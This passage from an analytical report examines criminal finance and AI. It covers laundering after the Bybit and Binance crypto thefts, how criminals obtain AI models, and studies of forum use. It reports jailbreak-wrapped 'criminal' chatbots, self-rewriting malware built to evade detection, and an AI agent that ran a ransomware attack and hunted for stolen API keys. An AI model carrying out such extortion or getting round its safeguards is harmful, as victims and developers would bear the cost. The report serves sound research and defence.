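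Owen and També cite a finding by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of governments that tracks North Korea, that all of the Bybit money had been converted to cash or bank deposits by September 2025. That is roughly $210 million a month, four times the rate that Redbord considered too high. The laundering network may have grown, TRM may have underestimated it, or brokers may have paid North Korea while still holding many of the coins.

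### The Binance theft

In a much larger theft on 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance. The money left across 20 blockchains in about 20 minutes, according to *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean unit it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft.

Billions of dollars of the stolen funds were in stablecoins, which can be frozen, so the thieves had to hurry. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how they moved $500 million of stablecoins to a wallet used for swapping. In nearly 20 minutes they turned $325 million of it into $285 million in ether, a loss of 12%. Accepting that loss made sense if they thought the chance of a freeze was higher than 12%. Ten minutes later, they stopped swapping and scattered the remaining $175 million across other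 wallets. The first freezes came at 5:14 p.m. Eastern Time, 54 minutes after the theft began.

By the next morning, Binance said just under half of the money was frozen. The US Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), published on 23 November, reports that more than $2.9 billion was frozen, seized or returned, and announces a court action to forfeit $1.1 billion of stolen coins. The thieves had therefore lost control of about 45% of the money, fifteen times the share after the Bybit theft. Much of the difference is probably due to the type of coin stolen, since the Bybit thieves took mostly ether. The response was also quick, and the Secret Service says its investigators froze some of the money within minutes.

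The blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic has followed the rest. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that the thieves had converted about $175 million to bitcoin as of 7 November, but had not moved their main holdings of ether. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that by 22 November, $149 million in bitcoin had gone into coinjoins, transactions that combine several people's coins to hide whose are whose. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack. Subtracting this $2.35 billion and the frozen money from the total leaves about $1.1 billion, or 18%, which includes the coins in coinjoins and whatever the thieves lost in swaps.

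North Korea may not own all of the remaining coins. In *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, says that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. But nearly all the Binance freezes came within a day, probably before TraderTraitor could have sold much, so it most likely bore the loss itself. The FBI has also published the thieves' addresses. Buyers would want a steep discount on coins that every exchange is looking for, which may be one reason so many have not moved.

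### How much the Chinese-language networks launder

The launderers Barnhart describes belong to a large trade that serves many kinds of criminals. Estimates of its size differ widely. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), Chainalysis counted more than $82 billion in laundered cryptocurrency in 2025 and attributed $16.1 billion of it to Chinese-language networks. TRM Labs estimates that these networks processed more than $100 billion that year.

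Chainalysis's $16.1 billion covers laundering networks, in which it has identified nearly 1,800 active wallets. TRM's total also includes escrow services such as guarantee marketplaces, so it could include payments for SIM cards. It may also count money twice, as TRM's total for Xinbi seems to. Halving TRM's total to correct for double counting would still leave about $50 billion, three times Chainalysis's figure.

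TRM Labs also reports that illicit wallets sent just over $60 billion to services of any kind in 2025. The Chinese-language networks cannot have received more than that directly from those wallets, so much of the $100 billion must be money that TRM counted more than once or that came from wallets it had not labelled illicit. Chainalysis's figure is the better estimate of laundering alone, although it is probably too low because no firm can identify every wallet.

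The launderers' income could be large enough to support a reinvestment loop. At an assumed fee of 5%, laundering $16.1 billion would bring in about $800 million, nearly as much as all ransomware groups collected in 2025. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis says that the laundering groups "are growing exponentially", and their active wallets have gone from a handful to nearly 1,800 in a few years. The wallet count may overstate their growth, because wallets cost almost nothing to create and Chainalysis has become better at finding them. It is also unclear from the count whether the groups paid for their growth from fees. They may have grown because the scam trade was supplying plenty of new customers.

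### A range for *f*

Reliable figures for the broker's discount are scarce, so the following estimates use both 5% and 20%. They also assume that ordinary swaps and bridges cost 1% in total. The figures for the share lost to freezes come from the Bybit and Binance thefts and from Blockchain.News' *Binance Research* (2026), which cites estimates that victims or the authorities recovered 8.3% to 13.2% of stolen cryptocurrency in 2025. The last column uses the return and loss rate from the original worked example.

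| Case | Frozen or recovered | *f* with a 5% discount | *f* with a 20% discount | Reinvestment rate needed to avoid shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | 3% | 9% | 23% | 41–49% |
| Typical theft in 2025 | 11% | 16% | 30% | 45–53% |
| Binance | 45% | 48% | 56% | 72–86% |

In the first two cases, laundering slows a group down but seldom determines whether it grows. Moving from the lowest to the highest estimate of laundering costs raises the reinvestment rate a group needs by 12 percentage points. That is much less than the uncertainty from the Conti records alone, which are consistent with a rate anywhere between 14% and 61%. Freezes on the scale of the Binance case would stop most reinvestment loops, but they are unlikely to happen to a ransomware group that collects a few hundred thousand dollars in bitcoin from a company that would rather keep quiet.

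All three cases are thefts from companies that noticed quickly. Binance's researchers estimate that authorities seized about 11% of all illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, compared with less than 1% of criminal money in the ordinary financial system. Blockchain.News reports that the gap remains even without the US seizure of $15 billion in bitcoin linked to Prince Group. But the 11% is an average, and if a few large seizures make up much of it, most scam centres and ransomware groups lose less than that.

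Launderers charge for all the money they handle, so their fees are a larger share of profit than of revenue. If a group takes in $10 million, has running costs of $4 million and pays 15% to launder everything, the launderers get $1.5 million, a quarter of the group's $6 million profit before laundering fees.

But a group can avoid part of the cost by not cashing out. Conti paid wages in bitcoin, and vendors on guarantee marketplaces accept stablecoins, so the money a group spends on staff and tools may not need to pass through a broker. Buying a house usually requires money in a bank. If cashing out costs 20%, a dollar of cryptocurrency buys a dollar's worth of malware but only 80 cents' worth of house. Stricter exchanges widen this gap, which makes reinvesting in crime relatively more attractive. Levi warned that controls on ordinary laundering could have the same effect.

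### AI at the identity check

AI could lower *f* by making laundering cheaper, but so far it seems to help with only one step. TRM Labs has not yet seen AI used to launder ransoms on-chain. It thinks this is probably because instant swaps, bridges and mixers are already highly automated, which leaves AI little to add.

The Binance laundering fits this explanation. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets in the first few days, with the money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. Greig reports that Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation under human oversight was more likely than an AI agent. A transaction looks the same on a blockchain whether a fixed rule or a language model generated it, so nobody can be sure, and TRM's failure to see AI is only weak evidence that launderers don't use it. TRM's argument that launderers have little need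 for AI is more convincing.

Proving who owns an account is harder to automate without AI. Owen and També describe two kinds of mule. One sells an account and disappears, which is cheap and leaves the police little to follow, but the account becomes useless if the exchange later asks the owner to appear on camera. The other stays in touch and can answer the exchange's questions, but costs more and leaves a trail of messages. A convincing deepfake lets a launderer use the cheap kind where only the expensive kind would have worked before.

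TRM found a vendor offering a model of one person's face for about $500 and a one-year deepfake package for about $3,000. If the package cut the cost of cashing out by one percentage point, it would pay for itself once a group had cashed out $300,000. Some vendors also use AI to pass the checks that an exchange requires before it releases frozen money. Getting that money released would gain a group far more than a small saving on fees.

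Launderers used fake identities before generative AI. Owen and També list doctored photographs among the methods that North Korea's launderers used at exchanges in 2018. AI has made such fakes cheaper and extended them to live video, but exchanges now also use AI to detect them. Neither study measures how often the fakes get through, so it is unclear whether launderers are better off overall. Launderers may also be using AI to write complaints. One exchange employee says customers linked to North Korea used to give up after one refusal to release their money, but now they may send 50 to 70 complaints, some in such elaborate English that a writing tool may have produced them.

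The Binance theft also involved AI, though the best-documented AI tools were Binance's own. According to Binance's account in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the intrusion began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding product downloaded a tampered installer. In September, someone posing as a project director interviewed an engineer for a job and got more malware onto the engineer's work computer. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on its wallets.

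This account doesn't show that the attackers used their own AI models. Companies give internal AI tools access to many systems so that employees can work faster, and an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may get the same access without paying anything. The account is preliminary. Binance first suspected a single laptop, and it has an interest in making the attack sound difficult. It plans to ask outside experts to review its findings.

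### What owners buy

Money that survives laundering can still go to things that add nothing to a group's capability. *Profitability, Power, or Proximity?* (Kruisbergen, Kleemans and Kouwenberg, 2015) uses Dutch police files from 150 large investigations into organised crime to examine the assets that investigators found. The offenders had mostly bought homes, other property and small companies in familiar trades, usually in the Netherlands or their country of origin. Kruisbergen and colleagues concluded that closeness explained these choices better than profit or a wish for power.

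People who invest this way are not looking for the highest return, which makes it less likely that they put all their spare money into improving their criminal operations. But the study can't provide a reinvestment rate because it covers only investments in the legal economy, so money spent on another shipment of drugs would not appear in it. Few of its cases involved online crime. *Money Talks* (2019), a later study by Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues, did include online offenders and found that offenders still preferred cash, even those who sold drugs for bitcoin.

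US prosecutors describe the same habits on a much larger scale in their case against Chen Zhi, Prince Group's chairman. In October 2025, they charged Chen over the group's alleged scam compounds and sought the forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth $15 billion. They allege that Chen and his associates spent scam money on yachts, private jets, holiday homes and a Picasso, and put some into legal businesses, including bitcoin mining, which produced new coins with no criminal history.

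The prosecutors also say that the group had 1,250 phones at two sites, which controlled 76,000 social-media accounts. Even at $500 each, the phones would have cost only $625,000, a tiny fraction of the fortune in bitcoin. If the allegations are true, lack of money did not limit the group's growth. The group probably had more trouble finding workers, buildings and officials willing to ignore its crimes.

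The $15 billion overstates what Chen chose to leave unspent, because most of it came from the later rise in bitcoin's price. Blockchain analysts have also linked the coins to an apparent theft from one of Chen's mining businesses in December 2020, after which Chen may not have controlled them. But the coins were already worth about $3 billion then, so Chen was probably not reinvesting every dollar of profit in more capability.

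Some purchases are hard to classify. A mining company can be both a legal investment and a way to launder money, and an office block can house a scam centre. Buying such assets can therefore add to a criminal group's capability, even if a police file lists them as ordinary.

### When the owner is a state

North Korea's government decides what happens to the money its hackers steal, and it can give a hacking unit more than the unit earned or much less. The reinvestment rate of a unit such as TraderTraitor therefore depends on a state budget that also covers an army and a weapons programme.

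Outsiders know little about how the North Korean government divides the money. RUSI's *Upholding North Korea Sanctions in the Age of Decentralised Finance* states that the proceeds help pay for ballistic missiles and stronger cyber capabilities. The spending on cyber capabilities would be a form of reinvestment. Recorded Future (2023) found that thefts and missile launches had both increased greatly, but that it was unclear how much of the stolen money paid for launches. The share that went back into hacking is at least as hard to estimate.

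State ownership also removes some of the limits that Peter Reuter described. A government can fund an operation that earns nothing for months, as the one against Binance did between June and October, so the unit doesn't need savings or a lender. Hackers under government protection face little risk of arrest, which keeps the loss rate low. Freezing half of what they steal deprives the government of money but doesn't necessarily reduce the hackers' budget, and the government might even respond by ordering more thefts.

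The Binance theft explains most of the rise in the average loss to suspected North Korean hacks, so the rise is weaker evidence of a strong loop than it first appears. Greig reports Chainalysis figures that put total losses to these hacks at more than $13 billion since 2021, with the average loss per attack rising from $50 million that year to $185 million in 2026. TRM attributes about $600 million to North Korea in the first half of 2026, and the exchange Bitget blamed it for a $387 million theft in October. Adding the Binance theft brings the total to about $7.3 billion, which would be about 40 attacks at an average of $185 million. Without Binance, the other 39 would average about $25 million, half the 2021 figure. The true average without Binance could be higher, because this total leaves out any thefts between July and September other than those already named, but it would take more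 than $1 billion of further thefts to bring it back to $50 million.

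## Where criminals get their AI and what it adds

A criminal group needs hardly any profit to get AI. The leading models are expensive to develop, but their developers sell access cheaply, and other developers offer models as free downloads. In the accounting model, most of the benefit should therefore appear in *X*, the capability a group gets from AI that others paid to develop. The size of that benefit is hard to establish. Researchers who read criminal forums find that AI has changed little so far, while a survey of ransomware victims links it to 84% of attacks.

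### Four sources and their prices

Most criminals seem to start with the same chatbots as everyone else, which cost about $20 a month for a basic subscription. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines forum discussions from the first seven months of 2025. Among the study's threads that mentioned a legal AI product, 52.5% mentioned ChatGPT, 27.9% DeepSeek and 19.7% Claude, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 61 threads, so the order below ChatGPT means little.

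Forum sellers also offer accounts that somebody else pays for, including stolen ones with time left on the subscription. A stolen account on a basic plan saves the buyer less than $20 a month. Expensive plans leave room for larger discounts, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* found many forum members looking for cheap premium accounts because they kept hitting usage limits. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes the abuse of hijacked API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. These can be worth much more than an account, for example to a group that would otherwise pay for every page a model reads while searching a million stolen documents.

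Open-weight models cost nothing to download, but running a good one takes a powerful computer. Forum members find them slower and much less useful than commercial models. Open-weight models appeal mainly because the developer cannot monitor users or fix weak safeguards in copies already downloaded.

Chatbots that sellers advertise as built for crime have had the most publicity. The best known, WormGPT, closed in August 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. Rapid7 reports that the newer versions share no code with the original and are often just an interface to a model such as Grok or Mixtral, with added instructions meant to get round its safeguards. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* quotes a forum post in which people claiming to have built a much-publicised criminal chatbot, unnamed in the study, admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran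 on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download.

| Source | Typical price | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subscription | About $20 a month for a basic plan | Safeguards, and records that the developer keeps |
| Stolen account or API key | Less than the legal price | The owner or developer can cut it off |
| Open-weight model | Free, plus the cost of a computer | Slower and less capable |
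| Relabelled "criminal" chatbot | From a few dozen dollars to a few hundred a month, and thousands for the most elaborate | Often an ordinary model at a higher price |

Buyers of the relabelled chatbots also worry that the seller records their prompts or steals the data they upload. Since January 2026, forum members have complained more often about sellers who take money for access to Claude and deliver nothing. This fraud is another example of Herley and Florêncio's ripper tax, but it can't cost a careful buyer much because the genuine product is cheap and easy to get.

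### Borrowed models

Nobody has publicly identified a profit-seeking criminal group that trained a substantial model itself. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* concludes that essentially no one in the criminal underground has the money or knowledge to develop a leading model, and Rapid7 finds that most criminal AI services do not appear to use original models. Some criminals fine-tune existing models, which means training them a little further for a particular job. They can do this on a home computer with a good graphics card, though forum members report that it takes a long time. The scam syndicates whose in-house teams built deepfake and translation systems may also have started from models released by others.

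Cost partly explains why criminal groups don't train their own leading models. Training one takes at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and all ransomware groups together collected $820 million in 2025. The bitcoin fortune that US prosecutors attribute to Prince Group's chairman would have covered the expense, but even a group that rich would have had to find scarce chips and willing researchers, and it could have rented a comparable model for very little.

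In the accounting model, AI therefore barely affects *s*, the share of retained profit that a group reinvests. Conti's records illustrate the amounts, although the group broke up before ChatGPT existed. Subscriptions at $20 a month for the 81 people in its manager's budget would have cost $1,620, about 1% of the $146,294 payroll, and a rival that had never collected a ransom could have bought the same ones. If the subscriptions had made each person 10% more productive (an invented figure), Conti would have gained about $14,600 worth of work a month, or 40% of what it spent on its research and reverse-engineering teams, its clearest investment in new capability.

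Criminal groups can still spend profit on help with using a model. Dupont and colleagues found people offering to set up models and connect them to a buyer's other tools for an hourly fee. A group that pays for this is reinvesting in the ordinary way, and if the work makes its programmers or callers more productive, AI has raised *e* or *r*. But these purchases are small, and the sellers will work for anyone who pays.

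### What 97,895 forum threads contain

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, by researchers at three British universities, is the largest study of how ordinary cybercriminals use AI. Its title names two extreme scenarios. In a stand-alone complex, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal gang, and sellers package them as a product that one person can buy and leave running. In vibercrime, named after vibe coding (describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it), coding assistants make criminals somewhat more productive but leave their business much the same.

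The researchers used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They searched it for threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025 that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". This returned 97,895 threads, many of which had little to do with AI, because a single use of the word "model" was enough to include a thread.

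A topic model, which groups texts of similar meaning, then sorted the threads into 122 topics. Eleven were about AI, and they never contained more than 100 threads a month. The model failed to place 43.7% of the threads from six AI boards in any topic, so the real number of AI threads could be nearly twice as high. That would still be a small part of the forums' conversation.

Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads. They drew 300 at random from across the forums and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. About 80% of the threads it picked were relevant, but it almost always failed to sort them by how people were using AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. Selecting four fifths of the main sample for AI coding should make AI look more important than it is, which makes the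 researchers' modest findings more convincing.

The researchers found that AI mostly helped people who already had some skill. Experienced members used chatbots to correct errors and write routine code, which they had previously done by searching the web. Novices often couldn't tell what was wrong when the code failed, and found it easier to use the ready-made scripts that circulate on forums. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or make malware meaningfully better. They also argue that programming seldom held a cybercrime business back, and that administration, cashing out and dealing with customers were harder. Hardly anyone discussed using AI agents for those tasks.

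From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. The researchers conclude that safeguards add enough difficulty and delay to keep novices from working on a large scale. The complaints support this, though anyone who finds a lasting jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet about it. Safeguards also can't do much about the most common use, fixing ordinary programming errors, because the request looks the same whoever sends it.

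The study also found saturation, where each extra effort earns less because so many people are doing the same thing. Some members run junk websites for the advertising income, and AI let them produce many more pages. But visits fell, partly because Google had begun answering searches with AI summaries, so the owners made even more pages to compensate. In romance fraud, some members complained that they were losing victims to chatbots and that the people who remained had become suspicious. A few argued that a human correspondent was now worth more. In the model's terms, AI lowered the cost of each attempt, but *r* fell as its use spread.

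The number of forum threads about a tool is a poor guide to how much people use it, because discussion can fade either when a tool fails or when it becomes routine. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined. The researchers think this happened because the methods worked and members no longer needed to ask about them.

The researchers later extended the study to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The last seven months added nearly four fifths as many threads as the previous three years, though broader collection may explain some of the increase. From January, large numbers of members began using Claude for coding, as legal programmers were doing. Members also reported lower prices for software work, and many announced a finished AI-assisted product and then complained that they could not make money from it. The researchers describe AI coding as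 a new baseline instead of a source of extra profit, as one would expect when every competitor can get the same capability from outside.

### Invitation-only forums and closed groups

Anyone can join the forums in that study, so its findings may not hold for more professional criminals. Dupont and colleagues came closer to studying such criminals by working with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. Flare's search tool returned 12,707 threads for a question about malicious uses of AI. The researchers checked a summary of each thread and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums.

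Members of these forums had many of the same doubts. They complained about AI code that called nonexistent functions and about low-quality posts that other members had generated with chatbots. But the study also found more organised activity. Several elite forums had opened sections for AI, and sellers offered to run models for clients who lacked the equipment. Others advertised calling systems that phone potential fraud victims and pass promising ones to a person. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* found no comparable market for AI agents that would run the logistics of a cybercrime business.

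The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Dupont and colleagues kept only threads about criminal uses of AI, so they can show that such services are on sale but not how common they are. A calling system for fraud is also a simpler product than an agent that manages a network of infected computers. Dupont told Help Net Security that criminals would probably use AI systematically and profitably in scams before they did so in malware, partly because individuals have less AI protecting them than companies do. Dupont also proposed tracking the share of criminal products advertised as AI-powered, but conceded that advertising is not the same as adoption.

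Neither study can observe closed groups directly. Outsiders know how Black Basta's members used ChatGPT only because somebody leaked the group's internal chats. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* argues in response that if AI had greatly improved any type of cybercrime, somebody would have begun selling tools or guides for it on the forums. That argument is good for specialised tools but weaker for ordinary subscriptions, because a ransomware group that gets good results from a commercial coding assistant doesn't need to buy anything on a forum.

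Commercial AI creates one new risk for closed groups. Forum members warn each other that an AI developer can store and read their prompts, and they advise rotating accounts and leaving out identifying details. Conti's managers hid the nature of the business from some of their programmers. A member who pastes the group's code and messages into a chatbot gives much of that information to a company that police can approach. If this leads to arrests, AI will have raised the loss rate as well as *X*.

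### Cases that AI developers have found

AI developers can read conversations that forum researchers miss. TRM Labs summarises a 2025 case in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found a criminal using its coding agent to carry out most of an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 from victims to keep their stolen data private.

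The criminal's income can only be roughly estimated from the demands. If victims paid at the 15% rate that Coveware reported for data theft in the second quarter of 2026, two or three of the 17 would have paid. At $75,000 to $500,000 each, those payments would have totaled roughly $190,000 to $1.3 million. At the same rate, there is about a 6% chance that nobody paid. Even the lower estimate would be a very large return on a subscription and the criminal's time, and the criminal would not have needed profit from an earlier crime to start.

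In another case from 2025, Anthropic found someone selling ransomware kits that require no programming for $400 to $1,200. The kits are not much of a bargain, since LockBit sells access to its latest software for about $500. A kit's buyer keeps the whole ransom, whereas LockBit takes about a fifth, or $12,000 from a payment of $60,000, but the buyer has no established name or leak site to rely on. AI helped the seller more than the buyers, because it let the seller enter a market that used to require good programming skills. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* found little sign of this on forums, and a single seller does not show that it is common.

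Google's investigators have found malware that uses AI while it runs. TRM links one example, PROMPTSTEAL, to the Russian state hackers known as APT28. Another, PROMPTFLUX, is still a prototype and rewrites its own code to avoid detection. The security company ESET found experimental AI-generated ransomware called PROMPTLOCK. TRM does not connect any of the three to a ransom.

Google has found an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI's help. Nothing on the forums suggested that criminals could do this, so the most capable attackers may be well ahead of the people who post there. If AI makes zero-days cheap, rich groups such as Cl0p will lose much of the advantage they had from being able to buy them.

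Developers' reports are also biased, because a developer sees only the criminals who use its service and publishes only the cases its staff caught and thought worth describing. Someone running an open-weight model at home never appears. The reports show what criminals have done with AI, but not how often others fail. Dupont and colleagues point to Anthropic's account of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, in which the model's false results hindered the attackers. Such failures could be common among criminals nobody has written about.

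### TRM's adoption index

TRM Labs' AI-in-Crime Adoption Index rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. The index covers scams, hacking, ransomware and drug markets, and scores each from 0 to 100 on prevalence, breadth and sophistication. Prevalence is the share of known activity that involves AI. Breadth is how many of five stages (targeting, deception, execution, laundering and cashing out) show AI in use. Sophistication ranges from simple generated text to autonomous systems. TRM combines these in a weighted score, and its experts use their judgement where they have no direct measurement.

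The score can rise quickly because breadth and sophistication depend on what anyone has done at least once, not on how many people do it. Suppose the three components have equal weight and researchers document AI in three more of the five stages of a crime. Breadth goes up by 60 points and the overall score for that crime by 20, even if the share of criminals using AI stays the same. TRM counts a capability in a given year only if a source from that time shows it existed, which keeps hindsight from affecting the score. But researchers and journalists now search much harder for criminal AI than they did in 2024, so they are more likely to find it.

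TRM attributes most of the rise to scams and hacking, where criminals can now buy automated tools ready-made. Neither this trend nor any of the three components measures profit, which may not rise with them. For example, TRM says AI already helps most ransomware operations with phishing and getting into networks, yet their total revenue did not grow in 2025. The JadePuffer attack of July 2026, carried out by an AI agent, counts as highly sophisticated even though its victim had no reliable way to pay.

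TRM also suggests that AI may help explain why the number of active ransomware groups grew by 21% between 2024 and 2025. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports a similar rise at the incident-response firm S-RM, which dealt with 67 groups in 2025, up from 58. But the number of groups would probably have risen without AI, because members of BlackCat and LockBit had to join or form other groups after the police disrupted theirs.

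### How ransomware victims could know

Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure for AI use, stating that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". Semperis sells software that protects companies' login systems. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes the same figure as a share of victims. The survey covered 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026).

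Semperis also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an AI-based attack, and that 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems. These add up to 84%, so the headline figure is probably their sum. If it is, only 40% of respondents said that the attackers brought AI with them. The 44% described something closer to the Binance intrusion, in which hackers used the company's own AI tools.

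Some uses of AI were easier for respondents to detect than others. A company can check its own logs to see if an intruder used its AI system. It may discover an imitation of an executive's voice when the real executive denies having called. Malware that contacts a language model leaves traces that an investigator can find. But a well-written phishing email looks the same whether it came from a chatbot or a fluent criminal, and no victim could have known that Black Basta's programmers had asked ChatGPT to find a bug. The survey must therefore miss some uses of AI, and it probably includes attacks in which staff only guessed that AI was involved.

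Other answers in the survey are also surprisingly high. Nineteen per cent of respondents, or about 230 organisations, reported that the attackers had physically broken in, which would be extraordinary for a crime that people usually commit from another country. Inflated figures have been published before. Dupont and colleagues mention a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management which claimed that 80% of ransomware involved AI. Security professionals soon debunked that claim.

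Victims are in an even worse position to judge how much AI helped, because they would have to compare the attack with the same attack carried out without AI. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) found that 65% of victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. They credited it with more convincing phishing emails and impersonation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026). Still, AI has not made victims more willing to pay. In Semperis's surveys, the share of organisations that paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 59% in 2026.

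Investigators' experience suggests that the deeper uses of AI are still rare. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu, November 2026) describes a ransomware attack in which a person and an AI agent divided the work. It was the first such case that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. If agents were running even a tenth of attacks, Bitdefender should have seen one sooner. Most of Semperis's 84% must therefore refer to something more ordinary, such as better emails.

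### More money from stolen data

AI is perhaps most likely to increase ransomware revenue after the break-in. RUSI expects it to matter most in the use of stolen data, first by finding material that frightens the victim into paying and later by making the data easier to sell. The main example of AI being used to find such material is FulcrumSec's use of a language model during a negotiation. Rapid7 points out that this work doesn't require a model built for crime, since any capable model can summarise documents and pick out the sensitive ones.

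DragonForce's data-analysis service charges 20% of the ransom, which would leave an affiliate who normally keeps 80% with 60%. To break even, the affiliate would need the expected ransom to rise by a third. At the 15% payment rate that Coveware reports for data theft, one more victim in every twenty would have to pay, or payments would have to be a third larger. An affiliate who did the same analysis with an ordinary chatbot subscription would keep almost all of the gain, so DragonForce can charge that much only if its staff add something the chatbot does not.

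It isn't clear that criminals would get more money from victims by using AI to find sensitive files. The large payments Silent Ransom received from law firms suggest that companies will pay a lot to protect certain secrets, and AI could help other groups find such secrets in unsorted files. But most victims of Cl0p's Oracle campaign refused to pay even though their data was sensitive. A model can identify the document that would embarrass a victim most, but that doesn't make the criminal's promise to delete it any more believable.

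The second idea could make that problem worse. In March 2026 a dark-web marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened to sell data from ransomware attacks. Groups can use it to earn money from victims who refuse to pay, and from those who paid in the past if the group kept their data, as LockBit did. If this became normal, companies would have even less reason to pay.

Groups could easily lose more from this trade-off than they gain. Suppose a group steals data from 100 companies and 15 pay $60,000 each, for $900,000 in total. Selling the data of the other 85 for $1,000 per company, an invented price, would earn it another $85,000. But if those sales put off just two of the paying victims, it would lose $120,000. A group that sold only the data of companies that refused to pay might avoid this loss and might frighten others into paying, but it would have to convince victims that it kept to that rule.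 RUSI found limited evidence that groups had widely adopted either use of stolen data.

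## Automated attacks that could pay for themselves

Nearly all the attacks described so far needed people to choose victims, break in, negotiate or move money. Those people want a share of the proceeds, and they can leak information, steal or talk to the police. If AI did almost all the work, a criminal could reinvest the proceeds of one attack directly in more AI use without recruiting anyone.

An automated attack can pay for itself only if it earns more than it costs and the attacker has a way to collect the money. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and has a probability *p* of bringing in *V*, and laundering takes a fraction *f* of the proceeds. Each dollar spent returns an average of *p* × *V* × (1 − *f*) / *c* dollars. If the result is above 1, a criminal who reinvests the proceeds can expect their money to grow for as long as new targets are as profitable as earlier ones.

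### JadePuffer

In late June 2026 an AI agent broke into a server, used it to reach a company's database, encrypted part of the data and left a ransom note. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes this as the first documented case of agentic ransomware, in which a language model carried out the whole extortion. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, the security company that discovered the attack. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. It once replaced a failed step with a working one in 31 seconds, faster than a person could have read the error and written the fix. Its code also contained comments explaining why it had chosen each target, which human attackers rarely write.

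A person still did some of the work. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that someone chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had an administrator's password for the database that it hadn't found during the attack, so someone had probably obtained it in an earlier break-in. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who complains that many reports focus on the model and neglect its operator. Walton thinks the operator behaved like an amateur.

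Clark and Walton mostly agree on the facts, but Clark emphasises what the agent did once it was running, and Walton emphasises who was directing it. The preparation matters more for the economics, because an operator can use the same servers for many attacks but has to choose a victim and find a password each time, unless agents take over those jobs too.

The attack probably earned nothing. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries with a random key that it displayed once and never saved, so the victim could not have recovered them by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in programming manuals. The wallet is real, and its owner immediately transfers out every deposit. The operator could own it, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. Clark suggests that the model may instead have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom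 would have gone to a stranger.

JadePuffer returned in July with better software. According to *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026), the new version targeted the files of trained AI models, which Sysdig estimates would each cost a victim $75,000 to $500,000 to reproduce. It also handled its encryption keys properly, so the operator could in principle sell victims a way to recover their files. But it could not steal data and had no leak site, so a victim with recent backups had little reason to pay. The operator improved the attack within weeks, even though the first attempt had almost certainly made no profit to reinvest.

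The second attack hit the same server that the agent had first entered in June. Clark mentions text planted on a target and a "jail" that recorded the agent's files, which suggests that this server was a decoy belonging to researchers, who would not have paid.

The agent also searched the server for keys to commercial AI services. Stolen keys could create a direct reinvestment loop, because an attacker can use them to run more AI without having to persuade a victim or launder money. Clark points out that an attacker who runs an agent on stolen access pays almost nothing for it, but does not show that JadePuffer did this. The loop would end when the owner noticed the bill and cancelled the key.

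### The 70-cent ransomware run

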